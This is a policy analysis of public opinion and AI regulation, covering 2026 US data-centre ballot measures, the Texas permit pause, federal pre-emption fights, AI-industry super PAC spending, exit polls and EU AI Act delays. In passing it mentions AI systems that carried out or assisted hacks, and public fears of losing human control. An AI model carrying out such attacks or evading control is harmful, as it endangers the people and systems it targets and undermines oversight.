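Electricity bills seem to be the most widespread grievance. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Capital B that people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University as saying that concern about home electricity bills and the grid was equally strong in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming areas. The ballot measures are consistent with this, since the most common approach was to cap a data centre's electrical demand, usually at 25 megawatts. Opponents also complain about water use, the loss of open land and noise from cooling systems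 and generators, but how these complaints rank is less clear.

Many opponents of data centres would probably object just as strongly to a factory that used as much power and water. A measure in Grove City, Ohio, requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80 per cent voted against data centres, residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and lorries. Matt Sforza, a teacher in Sunbury, Ohio, planned to vote for a local ban on large data centres even though he thought they were probably necessary. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by the Hindustan Times as *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom*, that data centres should not be next to schools and homes.

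Some observers think the votes reflect more than local grievances. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres "a convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. The caps on electrical demand are ambiguous evidence. They allow ordinary data centres, which suggests that size is the problem, but the largest proposed facilities are also the ones designed for AI. Exit polls don't separate opposition to AI from opposition to data centres either, because voters were asked about "AI and data centers" together.

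The two motives can also reinforce each other. People who distrust AI have less reason to put up with noise or higher electricity bills for its sake, so they may oppose a data centre they would otherwise tolerate. Higher bills are also a harm people expect from the growth of AI, and in that broad sense the votes express opinion on AI risk. They are much weaker evidence of opinion on fraud, job loss or loss of human control, which a town cannot reduce by rejecting a data centre.

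### The fight in Wilmington, Ohio

A developer proposed a $6 billion data centre in Wilmington, a small city in Ohio. The city rezoned four parcels for it from rural residential to light industrial. By late February 2026, Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development was collecting signatures for a referendum to overturn the rezoning.

The group needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35 per cent of the roughly 3,200 votes cast in the last election for governor. On 20 March it submitted 1,529, enough to qualify even if a quarter were rejected.

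In the November referendum, voters said "no" to all four questions on whether to let the rezoning go ahead. The developer therefore cannot build on that land unless the city rezones it again, which could prompt another petition.

Opponents needed about a thousand valid signatures and then a majority of the vote. They did not have to persuade the council that it was wrong or convince anyone that AI was dangerous. The result also fits Matsusaka's finding that legislators often vote against their district's majority on laws that later go to a referendum.

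### The results of 3 November

Bonatesta sorted the 41 measures for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The table groups them by state and type.

| State | Full or partial ban | Moratorium | Voter approval | Other binding measure | Advisory question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 11 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 21 |
| Illinois | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Maine | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
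| Kansas | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| California | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Florida | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wisconsin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nevada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New Jersey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| North Dakota | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 17 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 41 |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected a rule that would have required public hearings on large industrial projects, including data centres, though CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* describes them as having approved a data centre.

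News organisations gave different but compatible totals. CNBC, like Ballotpedia, counted every measure and reached 41, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Semafor counted only restrictions that passed and found more than 30, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Semafor may also have used early returns. On election night, Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), showed 33 restrictions passed or leading, with about a dozen measures uncounted.

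Voters passed only 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres. In the other 13 results against developers, voters rejected questions favouring data centres, as in Wilmington. Redbud counts both as votes to restrict. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Ohio accounted for 21 of the restrictions, but these also include both measures that passed (15) and measures that failed (six).

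Cato's point about Ohio is a reason not to treat the results as a national poll. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so most votes took place where opponents had already organised. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, 76 and 77 per cent voted for outright bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Ohio Northern University's statewide poll a few weeks earlier found a much smaller majority, 55 per cent of adults, opposed to data centres in their communities.

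Capital B also overstates the results by saying that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Nine of the questions were advisory, so officials can ignore the answers. Many of the bans apply only to large data centres, and state law often protects projects that already have approval.

### The Texas pause and the new governors

The largest interruption came from the Texas state government. On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The same day ERCOT, which operates the grid, stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to withhold permits for data centres until the audit was complete.

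Abbott had previously welcomed the industry. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that industry leaders praised the audit, while policy experts doubted it would slow construction much.

On 3 November Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later Abbott's office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities. The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, although ERCOT's findings were not due until 10 December. It gave an early permit to Musk's SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid connections apparently continued, as the National Law Review found no public notice lifting it as of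 28 November.

Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027, also wants to end the industry's tax breaks and make developers pay their full electricity costs. In Georgia, governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms told CBS that she would immediately sign an order pausing new construction and review tax incentives. These are still promises, and Bottoms acknowledged that her administration would have to examine existing agreements with developers. But Texas, Georgia and Ohio have more than 40 per cent of planned US data centre capacity, so even a short pause in Texas and Georgia could affect companies' national plans.

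### Slower building and safer AI

AI companies have begun to consider such delays. The morning after the election, OpenAI's leaders discussed whether to lower their expectations for computing capacity in 2027, a person familiar with the conversation told the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic had warned investors in October that moratoriums could delay or block facilities it needed. OpenAI also planned to rebrand data centres as "AI compute campuses".

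Critics of the local votes argue that they only move projects elsewhere. Analysts expect some developers to choose other states. Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, but gives no evidence that American voters caused this. Training an AI model in another county instead of Wilmington does not make it safer. Bans may also help companies that already have large data centres, because limits on new ones make existing capacity more valuable.

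Supporters can reply that moving is expensive, and gets more expensive as more places refuse. Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, estimated that 25 to 35 per cent of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was at risk. The votes also forced national politicians to pay attention. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the revolt "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" and supports a national moratorium.

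The reply is convincing about cost and attention, but much less so about safety. Delay makes AI safer only if governments or companies use the extra time to test models or write better rules, and none of the local measures requires them to. A governor could satisfy many opponents by making developers build their own power plants and recycle their water, which would let the data centres go ahead without changing the AI they run.

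### Voters' decisions and Abbott's

The binding local votes decided policy directly, so there is little doubt that public opinion influenced it. Most of the organised money supported the industry. Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the industry, says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by roughly 100 to 1. Even if the group exaggerates, industry lobbying cannot explain results that went against the industry.

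It is harder to tell what caused the Texas pauses. Before they began, opposition had been growing across the state all year among both Democrats and Republicans, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Abbott almost certainly knew about it, because Hinojosa often attacked his support for data centres. Abbott also asked the auditors to examine water use, tax incentives and effects on neighbourhoods, which were among residents' main complaints.

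But the grid operator also had reason to pause because it had received requests for five times the record demand and needed to find out which projects were real. Officials might have ordered the same review regardless of public opinion. In September the operator excluded 373 projects, which had requested a total of 302 gigawatts, from its first group study.

This explains the pause on grid connections better than the one on environmental permits, which cover air pollution and stormwater. Abbott stopped the permits six weeks before the election, and the regulator resumed them less than two weeks after he lost, before the audit's findings were published. His office's explanation, that ERCOT had finished collecting information, may be true, but the timing suggests that he was responding to voters and had less reason to hold back the permits once they had voted him out.

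## United States: federal AI law and the 2026 midterm elections

Local voters could stop a data centre, but Americans cannot vote directly on a federal AI law. Most have wanted AI regulated for years, yet Congress has still not passed a comprehensive statute. Public worries include job loss, chatbots that endanger children, hacking and loss of human control. On 3 November 2026 voters gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. More than half told an exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, although the main issues in the election were prices, the Iran war and President Trump. Public opinion probably helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, but it has been much less effective at getting a federal law passed.

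### Why majorities have not produced a law

The public wanted AI regulation before most of the bills were introduced. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found broad support in a 2023 survey for regulating AI, including by slowing its development or banning some advanced systems. Support was higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies.

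Politicians risked little by ignoring this demand, because few people based their vote on it. In April 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Ninety-three per cent named inflation, and only 6 per cent named AI or data centres. The staff were broadly right. In an October New York Times/Siena poll cited by the Cato Institute, less than 1 per cent of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked AI tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

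Even so, more voters were naming AI as an important issue. Navigator, a progressive polling project, recorded an increase from 7 to 21 per cent. Its figures are much higher than the New York Times result, probably because its respondents could name more than one issue. An issue that a fifth of voters name can matter in a close race, even if very few rank it first.

A minority can block even a popular bill at several points. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote indefinitely. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can pass it only with two-thirds of each chamber. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but too few to end a Senate filibuster or reach two-thirds in either chamber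 on their own.

| Hurdle | Votes needed if all members vote | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These rules make it easier to block a bill than to pass one. AI companies that oppose a bill can usually stop it with the support of 41 senators or the president, while its supporters usually need a House majority, 60 senators and the president's signature. This is one reason organised groups can have so much influence on American policy without persuading the public.

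Party leaders have not made a federal AI law easier to pass. Trump wanted light federal rules that would replace stricter state ones. In September 2026, some House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, published that month, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick way forward.

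### The attempts to override state laws

While Congress failed to write AI rules, the industry and its allies tried to stop states from writing their own. The Constitution lets federal law override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company cannot easily follow 50 different sets of rules. Opponents reply that if Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, nobody will regulate AI.

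| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | Ten-year moratorium | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband funds | In force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | One "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress has not enacted it |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Treats some state laws as already pre-empted | Commission asked for comments |
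| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act in the House | No new state duties for developers in three areas | Under revision |
| November 2026 | Proposed revision of that bill | Stronger state laws survive | Full text not yet public |

Senators agreed less than the 99 to 1 vote suggests, so the margin may overstate the influence of public opinion. Republican leaders had put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority. A compromise between two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, then collapsed. Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitation, moved to strike the moratorium. Cruz had been its main supporter, but he voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. Many Republican governors had also objected because they wanted to keep their states' laws.

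Voters' influence was probably indirect, since few can have known much about one clause in an enormous budget bill. Governors and senators could attack the moratorium as a threat to children and artists, and expected the public to agree. Its defenders would have had to tell voters that their state could not act against AI for ten years, when Congress had nothing to offer instead.

After losing in Congress, the administration turned to an executive order. Trump signed it on 11 December 2025, setting up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. California was the most exposed because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Techdirt's *Trump Pretends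 To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) objected to headlines announcing that Trump had blocked state laws, arguing that no president can do this by executive order.

The objection is correct, but pressure can work without legal authority. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law that relies mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law although a technology trade association had asked him to veto it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June states were increasingly regulating AI despite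 the president's warning.

The next attempt in Congress was narrower and had support from both parties. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill would apply only to developers of the largest systems, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to report AI incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing safety. In return, states could not impose new duties on them in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, though states would keep their laws on protecting minors and on companies that only use AI.

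Some Republicans thought even three years of pre-emption, instead of ten, was too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," the Utah state representative Doug Fiefia told a conference in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states.

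On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan proposed making the bill's standards a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, a state could keep a 72-hour deadline but not a 30-day one. The change would remove most of what the industry wanted from pre-emption, since companies would still face different rules in different states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate that a single standard would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. The estimate comes from the trade association's own economist and depends on his assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

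In 16 months, the leading proposal in Congress went from blocking nearly all state AI laws to protecting the strictest ones. Public opinion moved in the same direction, but the last step followed directly from the change in party control. Obernolte had not agreed to that step by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### State laws and the companies they cover

California, New York and Illinois show that American governments can regulate the most advanced AI when fewer people can block a bill. In all three states, one party controls the legislature and the governor's office, and a minority of legislators cannot filibuster.

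California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who reveal dangers. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since added its own law, SB 315.

AI companies helped decide how strict these laws would be. Much of the industry campaigned against a tougher California bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety measures before training and exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 replaced most of these provisions with transparency requirements, and Anthropic endorsed it. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.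 The changes cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

The state laws therefore broadly match what most people say they want, but there is little sign that public pressure shaped them. Specialist legislators wrote them with advice from researchers and safety groups, and governors weakened them after hearing from companies. Russia dropped compulsory AI labels altogether because businesses objected, whereas California and New York made large concessions to companies but kept some binding duties. A split in the industry helped these duties survive, since Anthropic's support made it harder for other developers to call the rules unworkable.

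Election results are mixed evidence of whether voters reward such laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in the US House in November, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original act. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, lost his primary.

### What the AI money bought

Bores was the first target of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). The network began in August 2025 and favors light federal rules in place of state ones. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, favors stricter rules and also has AI industry money, from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

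| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

These figures come from a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit republished while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The industry's side seems to have won more often, but the gap is weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI.

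A group could support 40 candidates who are almost certain to win and eight in close races. If 39 of the likely winners and two of the other eight won, its success rate would also be 41 out of 48, although it would have lost six of the eight races where its money could have mattered. A group that supports only candidates in difficult races may have a much lower success rate but have changed more results.

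The spending data fit this explanation. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in HR NEWS (2026), found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election while holding $34 million in cash. The Intercept attributes the retreat to the unpopularity of data centres and AI. If that is right, public opinion limited the industry's influence before the general election. But money also has more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote and party loyalty can't decide the result.

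Bores ran in one of these, the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million for him, depending on the count. With 85 per cent of votes counted, Bores had 35 per cent and Micah Lasher had 39.1 per cent. The retiring congressman, the governor and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher, and a Bloomberg-backed committee spent $10 million on him. Nobody can tell from this result whether the AI money decided the race. More of it supported Bores than opposed him, and some observers thought the attacks had helped him by letting him run against the industry.

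The victory also lost Leading the Future donations from two backers. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

The group's spending also failed to secure reliable allies. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's election for governor, but he then publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". In South Carolina, a committee closely linked to the network spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost a seat that Republicans had considered safe.

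Republicans did badly almost everywhere, so her defeat does not prove that AI money hurts a candidate, but many politicians seem to have concluded that it does. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes as saying that the party's message about beating China in AI "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

### What voters told the exit polls

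Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" one. Commentators have most often quoted the combined figure of 56 per cent.

Voters gave several other issues more weight than AI. Nearly nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026), and 74 per cent said the same of the Iran war, according to Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026). About a third of voters called the war crucial, compared with 23 per cent for AI. The two biggest issues overlapped because the war had raised fuel prices. Petrol cost $4.14 a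 gallon, the highest price ever on an election day.

Many people also voted to express support for or opposition to President Trump. In an Associated Press poll of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten said they wanted to express opposition to him, and fewer than two in ten wanted to support him (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump.

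Asianet Newsable reports that one company, SSRS, ran the exit poll for a consortium of news organisations. Several of these reports therefore probably draw on the same interviews, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. The results also depend on which question voters were asked. CNN asked for their top concern, and the six answers listed in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), from the economy at 39 per cent to crime at 3 per cent, add up to 100, so AI was apparently not an option. Those answers can't show how many voters would have chosen it. The question about "major" factors let voters endorse every issue they were asked about.

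Even a perfect exit poll could not show that AI changed anyone's vote, because it records what people say about a choice they have already made. If 560 of 1,000 voters called AI a major factor and 340 of those 560 voted Democratic, AI might have won over none of the 340, or 20, or 100, while the rest would have voted Democratic anyway because of prices or Trump. The poll would give the same figures in each case. Measuring AI's effect would require interviewing the same people before and after it became a campaign issue, or comparing similar districts where candidates did and did not talk about it.

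The best evidence that AI affected votes comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among people who opposed a data centre in their community, 48 per cent intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely than others to intend to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

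That rules out the simplest objection, that Democrats merely dislike data centres more, but others remain. People who were angry about electricity bills may have blamed both data centres and the party in power. Some may have taken their opinion of data centres from candidates they already liked. And 52 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres, so for many people opposing them was not enough reason to switch parties.

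Ohio is the most plausible case of an effect on a national race. The Republican senator Jon Husted had voted for tax breaks for data centre developers, and his opponent, Sherrod Brown, made an issue of it. Earlier in the year, the Republican committee for Senate elections had warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Fifty-five per cent of Ohio voters later called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But the shares were similar in Texas (57 per cent) and Mississippi (53 per cent), so these figures don't measure how much candidates fought over the issue locally.

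Republicans probably lost some votes over AI, mainly where higher electricity bills gave people a concrete reason to be angry, but the issue is very unlikely to have decided control of the House. With the president's approval rating at 38 per cent, an unpopular war under way and petrol prices at a record high for an election day, Republicans would have been expected to lose the House even if AI had not been an issue.

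### The White House Accord

Five weeks before the election, President Trump took a small step towards what the public wanted. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for advanced AI). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026).

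The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not a fine. The accord also does not address electricity bills, jobs or children's chatbots, which worry voters more than the internal controls of AI laboratories.

The timing suggests that the accord was a response to public worry, and a voluntary agreement let the president show concern without upsetting his donors. There is no direct evidence for this motive, and the accord could be explained equally well by a series of hacks that AI systems carried out or assisted that year, which alarmed officials and companies as well as voters. Either way, the accord let Republicans say that the government had acted, which may have reduced the pressure for a statute.

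### Since the election

Trump kept his position after the results. He wrote that he was 100 per cent behind super intelligence and would work with states that wanted to get rich from it, according to the Czech report *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump* (Lidovky.cz). He blamed Democrats for a fall in technology shares and threatened to penalise American companies that built data centres abroad. His executive order on state laws remains in force.

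Congress has moved fastest on electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also tell the energy regulator to protect households from the costs of data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). That majority is large enough to overcome a filibuster and, if it held, a veto. It included many Republicans, and the bill addressed the AI-related harm that voters felt most directly. Still, senators had introduced the bill before the election, and energy companies and builders have their own reasons to want faster permits.

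Many lawmakers in both parties also want tighter controls on selling AI chips to China, but more because of national security concerns than public opinion about AI.

Members of Congress have proposed many bills on the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to oversee it. A third bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. None has become law, and the strictest will be the hardest to enact for a majority that can't override a veto.

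Democrats can do more through investigations, which need no presidential signature. Committee chairs can summon executives and demand documents. Jones Walker expects this to be the most immediate change, according to *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). Hearings could reveal how companies handle safety incidents and keep the subject in the news. They could also become a substitute for legislation, particularly if committees compete for control. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own powers.

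### How much influence voters had

Opinion clearly came before policy in this case. Americans already wanted AI regulated in 2023, two years before the Senate rejected the moratorium and three before the FRONTIER Act. Politicians knew this, but the survey of congressional staff shows they doubted that voters would punish them for doing nothing. Some had changed their minds by the autumn of 2026, when Republicans were worrying about Husted and candidates of both parties were campaigning on AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills or children's safety.

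The strongest evidence that lawmakers acted on public opinion is their refusal to override state AI laws. Congress had two chances to do so, through the moratorium and the first version of the FRONTIER Act, and both met resistance from politicians who claimed to speak for the public. Much of that resistance could have come from governors protecting their own powers, but they would have had a harder time resisting if most voters had wanted the states to leave AI alone.

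The obstacles that make it hard for Congress to override state AI laws also make it hard to pass a federal law regulating AI companies. Public opposition could help stop the moratorium on state AI laws because it only had to add to other objections. To pass a strict federal statute, public support would have to overcome a filibuster, a veto and well-funded opponents, on an issue that few voters put first.

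If the next Congress passes a stronger law, voters' views on AI may still not be the main cause. In terms of the thermostat model, Trahan's revision looks more like the effect of a new party in power than of politicians adjusting to opinion. Voters who were angry about petrol prices gave power to a party that also favoured more AI regulation. Republicans offer a better test of responsiveness because their party has taken the opposite position. If Republicans in safe seats began to support binding rules on AI while the president still opposed them, the change would be much harder to explain without public opinion.

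## European Union and Britain: public support for regulation and delayed law

The European Union, unlike the US Congress, has passed a comprehensive AI law, but in July 2026 it postponed some of the law's main duties by up to 16 months. In 2024, Britain's government promised a narrower law on the most advanced AI, but it still had no bill at the end of November 2026. Most people in both places want AI regulated. Disputes over regulation involve harms such as police surveillance, unfair automated decisions and sexual images made without consent, and lawmakers acted fastest on the images.

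### How opinion reaches EU law

The European Commission, whose members are not directly elected, drafts EU laws and usually consults the public first. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each amend the draft. They then negotiate a common text, mostly in private, and both must approve it. People can also petition the Commission through a European Citizens' Initiative. If a million people sign, the Commission must reply, but it does not have to propose a law.

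In practice, organised groups use these channels more than individuals do. The Commission's 2020 consultation on its plans for AI received 1,215 contributions. Individuals sent 406 of them, in a union of about 450 million people, while companies and business associations sent 352 and civil society groups sent 160. Civil society groups also read later drafts, propose amendments and brief members of the Parliament for years afterwards.

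Voters also struggle to tell whom to blame for a clause they dislike, because it could have come from the Commission, the Parliament or their own government. Soroka's argument that federalism makes policy harder for the public to follow applies at least as well to the EU.

### Facial recognition in the AI Act

Campaigners had their clearest success with the AI Act's limits on facial recognition. A draft leaked in January 2020 showed that the Commission was considering banning the technology in public places for three to five years, but the Commission dropped the idea before publishing its plans. That November, civil society groups launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign, and soon began a citizens' initiative against mass biometric surveillance. Forty members of the Parliament from several parties wrote to the Commission in April 2021 asking for a ban on biometric surveillance in public places.

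The Commission published its draft AI Act a few days later. It would have banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing children and preventing terrorist attacks. In June 2023 the Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a version without the exceptions. The national governments had already agreed to seek more freedom for their police.

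| Issue | Governments, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Banned, with broad exceptions | Banned | Banned, with three groups of exceptions |
| Searching recorded footage for a face | Allowed under the high-risk rules | Only for serious crimes, with a judge's approval | Allowed for specific crimes, generally with outside approval |
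| Collecting faces in bulk from the internet or CCTV | No ban | Banned | Banned |
| National security | Exempt | No general exemption | Exempt |

Under the final law, police may use live facial recognition to look for victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in 16 listed types of serious crime. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the technology for any of these purposes, so opponents can still argue against it in national parliaments.

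The campaign began before the Commission's draft, legislators knew about it, and the Parliament adopted its main demand. But the Commission had considered a ban before the campaign started, and the EU's data protection authorities called for one on legal grounds. The citizens' initiative collected fewer than 100,000 signatures, less than a tenth of what it needed. This is good evidence that organised civil society influenced the law, but much weaker evidence that the wider public did. The governments' resistance most likely came from interior ministries and police forces, which wanted to keep a tool they found useful.

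### Who asked for the delay

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Developers must assess the risks, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses covered. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026.

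The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, moved that date to 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028, according to *AI Omnibus Act enters into force* (2026) by the trade body European Outdoor Group. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the EU published the final text only nine days before the original deadline, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

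In early July 2025, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had made a similar call the month before. The Commission at first refused, and a spokesman said there would be no pause and no grace period. But by the time the Commission proposed the Omnibus, France and Germany also supported postponing the high-risk rules. More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed weakening the EU's digital laws.

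The official reason for the delay was that Europe was not ready. According to the law firm CMS, technical standards and guidance were late, and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. This is a serious argument because parts of the AI Act depend on those standards. For example, the Act requires a program that ranks job applicants to be suitably accurate, but leaves standards bodies to work out how a company can demonstrate that. Without the standards, companies would have to guess how to comply, and a careless one could claim that its own test was good enough.

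Unreadiness explains a delay better than it explains why this one lets more systems avoid the high-risk duties. These duties generally do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its developer later changes its design significantly. A company that releases a hiring program in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the duties, while a competitor that releases the same program in January 2028 could not. Agent Liability EU, an anonymous website, quotes the Green politician Sergey Lagodinsky as calling this "a loophole". Legislators could have closed it by applying the postponed duties to old systems too.

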